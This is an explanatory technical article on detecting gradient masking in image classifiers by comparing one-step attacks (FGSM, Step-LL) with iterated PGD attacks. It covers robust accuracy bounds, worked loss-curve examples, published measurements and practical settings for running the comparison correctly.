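# Detecting gradient masking by comparing one-step and iterated adversarial attacks

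## Adversarial attacks, robust accuracy and gradient masking

Gradient masking is a fault in some machine-learning classifiers that makes them look harder to fool than they are. Most methods of fooling a classifier, called attacks, follow its gradient, the list of slopes showing how its error changes as each part of the input changes. If the gradient is masked, following it doesn't lead to the inputs that would fool the classifier, so the classifier scores well on a test of its resistance even though those inputs still exist. One check for masking that needs little computation compares an attack that computes the gradient once and takes a single large step with one that recomputes the gradient after each of many small steps.

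### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that take an image's pixel values and return a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require that the distance between the changed image x′ and the original x be small, and that the classifier's label for x′ differ from the true one.

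The size of a perturbation is usually measured by the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The evaluator fixes a perturbation budget ε and allows every image x′ whose ℓ∞ distance from x is at most ε. These images make up the ℓ∞ ball around x, which is actually a box because each pixel can move up or down by as much as ε independently of the others. A common budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image.

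*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain why such small changes to an input can change the prediction. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of n inputs. Changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect therefore grows with n, even though no input changes by more than ε. Even the 32-by-32 colour pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, have 3,072 inputs.

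An attacker's options also depend on access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of any defence, and can compute gradients by backpropagation, as in training, but with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. If the defence makes random choices, Athalye and colleagues assume the attacker knows their distribution but not their outcomes. A black-box attacker has less information, sometimes only the final label. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, sent chosen inputs to a classifier hosted by MetaMind and trained a substitute network using only the labels it returned. They then computed adversarial examples on the substitute, and the hosted classifier misclassified 84.24% of them.

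### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy under an attack A is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after A has changed them. The quantity of real interest is the share of inputs for which the classifier is right everywhere in the ball. Call that true robust accuracy. When A finds an adversarial example for some input, one certainly exists. When A finds nothing, there may be none, or A may have searched badly. So, for N test inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and for any A that stays within the budget,

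$$\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : \text{all } x' \text{ in the ball around } x_i \text{ get label } y_i\} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : A(x_i) \text{ gets label } y_i\}.$$

The left side is true robust accuracy and the right side is the accuracy an evaluator measures. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) make the same point about failures: testing gives a lower bound on the failure rate, but security requires an upper bound.

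The bound can be very loose. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained a WideResNet-28 network on CIFAR-10 without any defence. It classified 93% of unchanged images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 28% under a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255, and to zero under an iterated attack with the same budget. Using only the one-step attack would therefore have overstated the network's robustness.

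Running more attacks tightens the bound on robust accuracy, provided the evaluator counts an input as correct only if the classifier withstands all of them, because the measured accuracy can then only fall. However many attacks are run, they don't prove that the classifier is robust. Athalye and colleagues point out the resulting asymmetry, which is that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can work.

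### One-step attacks: FGSM and Step-LL

Training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the true label y a low probability. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes x to raise the loss. Close to x the loss is roughly linear in the change δ:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, with one slope per pixel. If this approximation were exact, the best δ in the box would be easy to write down: raise a pixel by ε where its slope is positive and lower it by ε where its slope is negative. That is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

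$$x_{\text{FGSM}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps the direction of each slope and discards its size. Implementations then clip the perturbed image to the valid pixel range, usually 0 to 1.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging point in the box of allowed perturbations around the image. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression model told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. In a deep network the loss is curved, so FGSM is only as good as its linear approximation of the loss at distance ε from the image.

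A variant called Step-LL (for "least likely") aims at a particular wrong label. It takes the label to which the network gives the lowest probability, $y_{LL} = \arg\min_y p(y \mid x)$, and moves so as to make that label more probable:

$$x_{\text{LL}} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big).$$

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for $y_{LL}$. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used Step-LL to train networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Their earlier *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this choice of target because many ImageNet classes are similar, and an attack that turns one breed of sled dog into another is not very interesting. Step-LL also doesn't need the true label.

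### The iterated attack: PGD

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single large step with T small ones:

$$x^0 = x + u, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big), \quad t = 0, \dots, T-1.$$

Each entry of the random start u comes from a uniform distribution between −ε and ε, so the attack usually begins at a point in the box other than the image itself. At each step, the attack computes the gradient at the current point $x^t$, takes its sign, and moves every pixel by the step size α. The projection Π then returns any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value, and keeps all pixels within the valid range. The last point, $x^T$, is the candidate adversarial example.

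Settings for iterated attacks vary. Kurakin and colleagues used no random start and moved each pixel by one brightness level per step, with ten steps for a budget of eight levels. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study, measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of size ε/4 from three random starts and kept the worst outcome for each image. Twenty such steps add up to 5ε, enough to cross the 2ε-wide box more than twice.

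FGSM is a special case of PGD. Set T = 1, α = ε and u = 0, and the update becomes

$$x^1 = \Pi\Big(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)\Big).$$

No pixel has moved by more than ε, so the projection onto the box changes nothing and $x^1$ is the FGSM image. The two attacks use the same budget, loss and kind of step, but PGD starts from a random point and recomputes the gradient at each step.

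Coding PGD directly from a published formula can produce the wrong attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made PGD the standard attack, prints the gradient at x instead of $x^t$. This is evidently a slip of notation, since the surrounding text describes ordinary PGD. But an attack coded literally from the formula would use the same sign pattern at every step and, after enough steps, end exactly where FGSM does. Comparing the two attacks would then show no difference for any classifier. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) prints ε in place of the step size α, which would make every step as long as the whole budget.

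### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence trains the network on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues state its aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change to one image can cause. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over the data, and the outer minimum is the lowest average that any choice of weights can achieve. If the inner maximum were truly small for every image, no adversarial example would exist within the budget.

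Nobody can compute that maximum for a network of realistic size, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the box. Training therefore uses the output of an attack instead. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM, which needs one extra gradient per image. Mądry and colleagues used PGD and tested whether it comes close to the maximum. For each of five images, they ran it from 100,000 random starts and found that the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, even though the runs ended at different points. This is decent evidence that more runs of the same kind would not find a much higher loss, but it cannot exclude an isolated higher peak, as they acknowledge. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) likewise used the loss from an iterated attack as a lower bound on the true maximum when evaluating a one-step attack.

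Because of this substitution, training can lower the loss without making the model robust. It lowers the loss on the images the attack produces, either by removing adversarial examples or by changing the shape of the loss around each image so that the attack no longer finds them. Training on one-step attacks is prone to the second outcome.

### What gradient masking is

Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that build a model which "does not have useful gradients". They illustrated it with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar stored example. Its output is constant almost everywhere and jumps at the boundaries, so an attacker has no gradient to follow.

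Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, explain the flaw in gradient masking with a thought experiment. Take a network that reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and make it report only "airplane". A tiny change to the picture no longer changes the output, so the attacker cannot tell which changes would bring the network closer to an error. But the network still classifies every image as it did before, so the defender has hidden its errors without correcting any.

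In the 2016 paper, Papernot and colleagues also measured the effect. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15, then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM fooled the classifier 10.12% of the time when computed on the classifier itself, and 38.54% of the time when computed on a substitute trained only on the classifier's labels. The black-box attack, which used the substitute, had less information but succeeded almost four times as often. This should not happen if the classifier's own gradient is a good guide to what fools it. With a training budget of 0.3, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%, and the researchers concluded that training had made the classifier resistant to the black-box attack.

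"Useful" is vague, and later papers define it differently. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) counts gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction as masking, whether or not the defender intended it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) uses a narrower definition based only on direction, under which a defence masks its gradients if the gradient at an input is a poor guide to where the closest adversarial examples lie.

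Gomes illustrates this with a point near a decision boundary, the line where the classifier's label changes. In an undefended classifier, the boundary is close to the point and the gradient points across it. Real robustness moves the boundary further away, while masking leaves it in place and changes the gradient's direction so that it no longer points across the boundary.

A made-up example with a single pixel shows how FGSM and PGD can differ. The attack budget is 1, and the classifier errs whenever the pixel rises by more than 0.5. The loss is lowest at a change of +0.05 and increases in both directions from there. At the original value the slope is slightly negative, so FGSM lowers the pixel by 1, where the label is still correct. PGD with small steps finds the error from any random start above +0.05, which means 47.5% of starts, and ends at −1 from the others. Three random starts give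 it about an 86% chance of finding the error. Without a random start, PGD would fail every time, like FGSM, even though the true robust accuracy on this input is zero.

Masking can come from a defence's design or from training. Athalye and colleagues reserve the name obfuscated gradients for masking that comes from the design, for instance because the defence contains a step with no derivative, makes random choices or runs a very long computation. They found it in seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference. Training can also give an ordinary architecture weights that produce misleading gradients, even when nobody is trying to defend the model. Boenisch and colleagues found masking in some networks trained with differential privacy, a method that clips the training gradients and adds noise to them to protect the people in the data. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025),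 classifiers trained on voting data became so confident that floating-point arithmetic rounded their gradients to zero. Masking is not limited to neural networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tests kernel classifiers, which score an input by its similarity to the training examples, and reports masking in one of them.

An evaluator can often find the component that breaks the gradient by reading the defence's code, and then design an attack that bypasses it. Learned masking has no such component because it is in the weights, so the evaluator has to detect it by measurement.

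## What a gap between one-step and iterated attacks shows

The gap is the robust accuracy under a one-step attack minus the robust accuracy under an iterated attack, in percentage points, on the same inputs and with the same budget. If a classifier labels 35% of the test images correctly under FGSM and 30% under PGD, the gap is 5 points. The size of the gap depends on how the loss varies inside the box of allowed images. For a linear classifier, the gap is zero.

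### The gap is zero for a linear classifier

Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of the score w·x + b. Its margin on an image, m(x) = y(w·x + b), is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y w·δ, a sum with one term per pixel. No pixel can change by more than ε, so pixel i can lower the margin by at most ε|wᵢ|. Adding up the pixels gives

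$$m(x+\delta) \;\ge\; m(x) - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| \;=\; m(x) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

An attack reaches this limit exactly when it sets $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$ for every pixel with a nonzero weight. FGSM does this in one step. The usual loss for such a classifier is $L = \ln(1+e^{-m})$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{y}{1+e^{m(x)}}\,w .$$

The fraction's size varies from image to image, but the sign of each gradient entry is always that of −y wᵢ. PGD therefore moves each pixel in the same direction at every step until the projection stops it at the edge of the box. If its steps add up to at least 2ε, PGD ends in the same corner as FGSM wherever it starts in the box, so the two attacks fool the same images.

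In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) give the result for other ways of measuring the perturbation. For example, if the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ, the best attack lowers the margin by ε times the Euclidean length of w. They also note that the more elaborate attacks from deep learning can't improve on FGSM for linear models, because a single step already finds the best attack.

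The argument holds only for two classes. With more, the gradient of the loss is $\sum_j p_j(x)\,(w_j - w_y)$, where $w_j$ is the weight vector of class j and $p_j(x)$ its probability. These probabilities change as the image moves toward the edge of the box, so an entry of the gradient can change sign. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that usually no single perturbation aligns with the weight vectors of all the classes. A linear classifier with ten classes can therefore have a gap between one-step and iterated attacks.

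One step can also be enough for some networks that are far from linear. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that for two-layer networks with random weights, one step along the gradient changes the predicted class with high probability. The step is shorter than the input by a factor of about √d, where d is the input dimension. The theorem may not apply to trained networks, because training can shape the loss in ways that random weights don't.

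### The kind of curvature that opens a gap

The gap is zero for the logistic loss above, even though the loss is curved, because its gradient changes in length from point to point but never in direction. More generally, FGSM finds the highest loss in the box whenever no entry of the gradient changes sign inside the box. Moving any pixel in FGSM's direction then never lowers the loss, wherever the other pixels are, so the corner FGSM picks has the highest loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, give a simpler but stricter condition, that FGSM is optimal if the gradient is constant throughout the box.

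So a gap between two well-run attacks is a sign of curvature, and specifically of curvature that turns the gradient. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, put this into a formula. They take the cosine of the angle between the gradient g at a point and the gradient after a step of size α in direction v. For small α,

$$1-\cos \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\|h_\perp\|^2, \qquad h = \frac{Hv}{\|g\|}.$$

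H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the loss's curvature, and $h_\perp$ is the part of h perpendicular to g. In the two-class linear example, Hv and g both point along w, so $h_\perp$ is zero. The formula holds only for small steps, so we can't use it to determine what happens a full ε away from the image.

A measure from Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, covers the whole box. It is the largest error that the straight-line approximation makes anywhere within the budget:

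$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\big| .$$

A limit on what FGSM can miss follows directly. Let δ* be the perturbation with the highest loss and δ_F the one that FGSM picks. Then

$$L(x+\delta^*) \le L(x)+\delta^*\!\cdot\nabla_x L(x)+\gamma \le L(x)+\delta_F\!\cdot\nabla_x L(x)+\gamma \le L(x+\delta_F)+2\gamma .$$

The first and last inequalities use the definition of γ. The middle one holds because the FGSM perturbation maximizes δ·∇L. The FGSM loss is therefore at most 2γ below the maximum loss.

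Qin and colleagues estimated γ during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. It was around 10 when the training attack took one or two steps, which makes the limit of 2γ useless, and around 0.1 when it took four or more, which makes the limit fairly tight. The true γ may be higher, because they searched for the maximum with a 50-step gradient attack, which may not have found it. They argue that gradient masking can't occur if the loss is close to linear near the image, and the inequality supports this. The converse doesn't hold, because a loss can bend a great deal inside the box without getting high enough to cause an error. Gomes accordingly warns that a strongly non-linear model isn't necessarily a weak one.

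### A worked example with one pixel

Three loss curves show how the two attacks can give different results. In each case, the classifier has two classes and a single input, which starts at 0 and may move by up to 1 in either direction. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the true label. The classifier errs when p falls below one half, which is when the loss exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The iterated attack starts at 0 and takes 50 steps of 0.04. Each curve joins the loss values in the table with straight lines.

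| Curve | Loss at each position | FGSM | Iterated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 at 0; 2.0 at 0.3; 0.1 at 1 | Ends at 1, loss 0.1: fails | Ends at 0.32, loss 1.95: succeeds |
| B | 0.2 at 0; 0.4 at 0.1; 0.3 at 0.2; 2.0 at 1 | Ends at 1, loss 2.0: succeeds | Ends at 0.08, loss 0.36: fails |
| C | 2.0 at −1; 0.1 at −0.05; 0.4 at 0.1; 0.1 at 1 | Ends at 1, loss 0.1: fails | Ends at 0.08, loss 0.36: fails |

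All three curves slope upwards at 0, so FGSM goes to 1 every time. On curve A, FGSM jumps over the peak at 0.3 and lands where the loss is low again. The iterated attack crosses the error threshold on its third step and then moves back and forth around the peak.

On curve B, the iterated attack climbs toward the small peak at 0.1 and steps past it to 0.12. The slope there is negative, so the attack steps back to 0.08 and alternates between these two points for its remaining steps. FGSM computes the gradient only at the starting point, so it passes over the dip.

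Curve C is the earlier one-pixel example with left and right swapped. The adversarial examples lie to the left, but both attacks move right and find none. As before, a random start would let the iterated attack succeed in just under half of its runs.

Across a test set, each image that only the iterated attack fools adds to the gap, and each image that only the one-step attack fools subtracts from it:

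$$\text{gap} = 100\times\frac{\#\{\text{only iterated succeeds}\}-\#\{\text{only one-step succeeds}\}}{N}.$$

Opposite results on different images can cancel in the gap between the two attacks' success rates. If, out of 100 images, only the iterated attack succeeds on 12 and only the one-step attack succeeds on 10, the iterated attack's success rate is 2 percentage points higher. That gap looks ordinary, even though the iterated attack missed 10 images on which a single step succeeded.

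### Positive gaps, small and large

Gomes's measurements on CIFAR-10 give examples of these gaps. Every attack had a budget of 8/255, and PGD took 25 steps, each a tenth of that budget. AutoAttack is a standard suite of attacks that needs no tuning. Some of its attacks use gradients, and others use only the classifier's outputs. The accuracies below are percentages of test images.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Gap |
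|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18, 20 epochs | 81.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Undefended ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.0 |
| FGSM at 8/255, no collapse | 67.0 | 33.5 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 6.0 |
| FGSM at 8/255, after collapse | 78.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.0 |
| FGSM at 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 5.5 |
| PGD at 16/255 | 53.5 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 1.0 |

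The accuracies are all multiples of 0.5, which would fit a sample of 200 images. If so, the 5.5-point gap is a net difference of 11 images, and differences of a point or two between gaps mean little.

A small positive gap is normal for a network with some real robustness. The network trained on PGD examples at 8/255 has one, and AutoAttack lowers its accuracy by only 2 points more. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same pattern while training a network on FGSM examples. Until about the 23rd epoch (pass through the training data), the average PGD loss was never more than 1.05 times the average FGSM loss. Just before the network lost its robustness to PGD, its accuracy was 43.5% under FGSM and 40.1% under PGD, a gap of 3.4 points.

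The network then collapsed, with its accuracy falling to zero under PGD and jumping to 86.7% under FGSM. This sudden failure of one-step adversarial training, called catastrophic overfitting, produces some of the largest gaps on record. The loss of a collapsed network resembles curve A. When Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply close to the image and then fell very quickly. Teymourian and colleagues varied the FGSM budget on a collapsed network. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255, because the larger step went past the misclassified region that the smaller step reached.

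Gomes proposes treating any large gap between a reasonable one-step attack and a stronger attack as a sign of gradient masking, since the first gradient was evidently a poor guide. But in his own results, the undefended ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs has a gap of 43 points. In many ordinary networks, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss a full perturbation budget away, so a large gap alone doesn't prove that a *defence* masks gradients.

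Tramèr and colleagues found the same thing in terms of loss. They describe a masked model as one in which the loss at the one-step example is far below the true maximum:

$$L(x_{\text{FGSM}}) \ll \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x').$$

On 1,000 ImageNet test images, Step-LL, the one-step attack aimed at the least likely label, produced 19% of the loss from an iterated attack on an undefended Inception v3 network. On the same kind of network trained on Step-LL examples, it produced 7%. Training weakened the one-step attack, but its loss was already far below the maximum before training.

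The other columns of Gomes's table help to tell the two situations apart. FGSM lowered the undefended network's accuracy by 54.5 points and the collapsed network's by only 5. The network trained on FGSM examples at 16/255 was more accurate under FGSM than on unchanged images, and its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 88.5% when the attack budget doubled. A competent attack does not get weaker with a larger budget, because the larger box contains the smaller one. However, PGD accuracy is zero for all these networks, so an evaluator who only wants to know whether the classifier is robust does not need to tell the two situations apart.

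One reason it is hard to set a threshold for a "large" gap is that the gap can't exceed the one-step accuracy. The undefended network trained for 20 epochs has a gap of only 3 points because FGSM alone fools it on nearly every image. Its gap is smaller than the PGD-trained network's at 8/255. Interpreting the gap therefore requires both the one-step and iterated accuracies.

The second is the budget. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that FGSM perturbations become less similar to PGD's, and weaker relative to them, as ε grows. This fits the derivation above, since the gradient can change direction more within a larger box. In Gomes's measurements, the network trained on PGD examples at 8/255 has a gap of 5.5 points when attacked at 8/255 and 9 points when attacked at 16/255.

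### Reversed gaps

The gap is reversed, or negative, when the one-step attack fools more images than the iterated attack. Athalye and colleagues write that the iterated attack is then probably "becoming stuck in its optimization search at a local minimum". For an attack that maximizes the loss, the sticking point is a local peak instead, as on curve B. A reversed gap is one of five warning signs in their paper, and the others involve black-box attacks, random sampling and larger budgets.

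In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) noticed a reversed gap in the published evaluation of SABRE, a defence that processes each input before classifying it. SABRE's accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. On a speech dataset, its reported accuracy was 83.57% with no attack, 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD, so the attacks were apparently making the classifier more accurate. Carlini traced the fault to one line of the evaluation code, which replaced the gradient of the processing step with a cruder approximation. With that line corrected, 100 steps of PGD reduced the accuracy to 0% on handwritten digits. The reversed gap was evidence that the attack was faulty, but Carlini had to read the code to find the cause.

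*Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a more recent case from attacks on a ResNet-20, a small image network. The attacks had a budget of 255/255, which allows any image and should bring accuracy to 0%. On one dataset, FGSM achieved this but none of the three iterated attacks did. The paper attributes their failure to gradient masking under the usual cross-entropy loss.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used set of recommendations, states the rule more cautiously, saying that a reversed gap "often indicates" an incorrect iterated attack. It suggests plotting the success rate against the number of steps, averaged over many attempts, and the loss against the number of steps for a single input. If the loss doesn't move mostly in the attacker's favour, a smaller step size may help.

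### Why "iterated is stronger" is not a theorem

Both the 2018 paper and the 2019 recommendations call iterated attacks "strictly" stronger than one-step attacks. This is true in the sense that an attacker who is free to choose the number of steps, the step size and the starting point can always choose FGSM's settings. But an iterated attack with fixed settings can be weaker than FGSM. An attack with 50 steps of 0.04 can't reproduce a single step of 1, and on curve B it does worse than that single step.

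If the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough, an iterated attack that starts at the original image will end with a loss at least as high as that image's. But FGSM may still reach a higher one. A better search method can't entirely remove this problem, because finding the best adversarial example is NP-hard, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion note. No known method finds it efficiently for every network, so any practical attack can miss it.

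PGD should be expected to beat FGSM only when it is run well. If PGD stops too early, FGSM can do better even when the gradient is perfect. Suppose PGD attacks a two-class linear classifier from the original image with ten steps of 0.05ε. Each pixel moves by half the budget ε, so the margin falls by only ½ε‖w‖₁, while FGSM lowers it by the full ε‖w‖₁. FGSM will then succeed on every image where PGD succeeds, and probably on others, even though the loss has no misleading peaks and the classifier does not mask its gradient. An evaluator should rule out mistakes like this in the attack before concluding that a classifier masks gradients.

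If an image counts as correct only when the classifier withstands both attacks, the resulting accuracy cannot be higher than the accuracy under the one-step attack alone. But this count also hides cases where the one-step attack lowers accuracy more than the iterated one, so the separate accuracies are still worth keeping.

### When there is no gap

Several different situations can produce a gap near zero. The loss may be close to linear, so one step is already nearly optimal. Both attacks may succeed on almost every image. The two attacks may succeed on different images but in about equal numbers. Both may also fail on the same images even though adversarial examples exist.

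Curve C is an example of the last of these. The slope at 0 predicts a loss of −1.8 at position −1, but the actual loss there is 2.0. This error of 3.8 makes γ large, and FGSM misses 1.9 of the available loss. The gap is still zero because the iterated attack moves in the same wrong direction. Athalye and colleagues warn that their signs "may not perfectly characterize all cases of masked gradients", and this comparison would show no sign of masking in a classifier whose loss looks like curve C for most images.

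The network that Gomes trained on PGD examples at 16/255 shows a mild version of the problem. Its gap at 8/255 is only 1 point, but AutoAttack lowers its accuracy 5 points further than PGD does. Two published defences in the same study also had small gaps but lost far more accuracy to AutoAttack.

Even when the gap is small because the loss really is smooth, the classifier may be weak. The linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked has a gap of zero by the derivation above, but it mislabelled 99% of the images under FGSM. Durgule tested this on small networks trained on PGD examples with different budgets. He recorded the whole attack path for 3,000 images per network, including the loss at each step and the angle between successive gradients. On average, these measurements were similar in networks with substantially different robust accuracies. The networks differed more clearly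 in how many steps PGD needed to cause the first error.

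## Running the comparison correctly

A gap between the classifier's accuracy under FGSM and under PGD can come from the classifier or from a mistake in running the attacks. Before comparing the two accuracies, the evaluator therefore sets the conditions that both attacks share, runs FGSM once, and then runs PGD with increasing computation until its result stops changing.

### Fixing the inputs, budget, loss and mode

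Both attacks need the same images, preferably a random sample of the test set. The classifier will get some of them wrong before any attack, and these should count as errors under both attacks. The developers of SABRE, the defence whose reversed gap Carlini traced to faulty code, replied to him that an iterated attack can be expected to beat a one-step attack only if it leaves misclassified inputs alone, and that common implementations perturb every input. PGD had raised SABRE's accuracy on speech by 12 points, so it must have corrected the label of at least 12% of the inputs. Counting the original errors as errors would have kept accuracy under PGD from rising above accuracy with no attack. The evaluation was still flawed, because an attack with the right gradient broke the defence.

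The budget has to be in the same units as the images. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) uses pixel values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 76.5, which is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many classifiers rescale each image by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the attack works on the rescaled values, a budget of 8/255 allows a change of only 2/255 in the original pixels. Putting the rescaling inside the classifier avoids this, because the attack then works on the original pixels.

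The evaluator should put the network in evaluation mode for both attacks and for the final count. In training mode, dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation rescales internal values using averages over the batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch.

Both attacks should also use the same loss, normally cross-entropy (the −ln p of the one-pixel example). If the network is very confident, this loss is so close to zero that rounding errors spoil its gradient. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found this problem in undefended networks. With a budget of 4/255, one small CIFAR-10 network was 28.66% accurate under FGSM and 6.26% under PGD. They repeated each attack on the images where it had failed, aiming at the second most likely label so that the loss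 was not near zero. The accuracies fell to 9.93% and 0.10%, and the gap shrank from 22.4 points to 9.8. Some of FGSM's improvement may have come from trying a second direction. An evaluator who sees a large gap should check how many of the images still classified correctly have a loss near zero before attributing the gap to the shape of the loss.

### One full step for FGSM

A library's PGD with one step is not equivalent to FGSM if the step size stays at, say, 2/255. Starting from the original image, it uses only a quarter of an 8/255 budget. The comparison can then show a large gap even for a two-class linear classifier, where the correct gap is zero.

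Adding a random start also changes the one-step attack. Random-FGSM first moves to a random nearby point, then takes a gradient step with the rest of the budget, typically ε/2. On another of Lee and Chandrakasan's small networks, accuracy was 19.50% under FGSM, 29.81% under random-FGSM and 2.55% under PGD. The gap to PGD is 17 points with FGSM and 27 with random-FGSM, so a published gap means little if the reader doesn't know which one-step attack was used.

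### Steps, starts and the best point for PGD

PGD can move a pixel by at most Tα in T steps of size α. Ten steps of 0.5/255 move it at most 5/255, so the attack cannot use the full budget if ε is 8/255. To reach the edge of the allowed box, Tα must be at least ε when the attack starts from the original image, and at least 2ε when it starts from a random point, because a pixel may begin at the opposite edge. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 12 steps of ε/6, which reach the edge from any starting point if the gradient keeps its direction.

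These are minimum values. An attack needs more steps if the gradient changes direction, because some steps then undo earlier ones. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated the published evaluation of a defence that combines several networks. That evaluation used ten steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031, so the steps added up to 0.030, just short of the budget. Robust accuracy on 100 images was 48% with ten steps and zero with 100 steps.

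The best step size depends on the classifier. Large steps can jump over small peaks in the loss, and small steps follow the slope more closely. Mosbach and colleagues tested several settings on classifiers of handwritten digits, using 1,000 images. One classifier was trained with logit squeezing, which penalises large raw scores, and another with PGD training. The table gives the classifiers' robust accuracy in percent.

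| PGD settings (budget 76.5) | Logit squeezing | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 2.55, one start | 70.6 | 95.2 |
| 200 steps of 50, one start | 39.0 | 92.7 |
| 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts | 5.0 | 88.0 |

The default 40 steps add up to 102, enough to reach the edge of the box from its centre but not to cross its full width of 153. The second row changes both the number and the size of the steps, so we can't tell which mattered more. An evaluator who stopped at the defaults would have overestimated logit squeezing's robustness by 65 points.

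Testing a grid of step sizes and step counts on a few hundred images is usually practical. An alternative is Auto-PGD, introduced alongside AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Auto-PGD begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If progress is poor, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

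The evaluator should run PGD once from the original image and then from several random starts. The first run matches FGSM most closely because both attacks begin with the same gradient. The random starts can reach errors that lie in the direction opposite to that gradient, as on curve C. Adding FGSM's result as another starting point would make the attack stronger, but PGD would then never do worse than FGSM, so the evaluator could no longer see a reversed gap.

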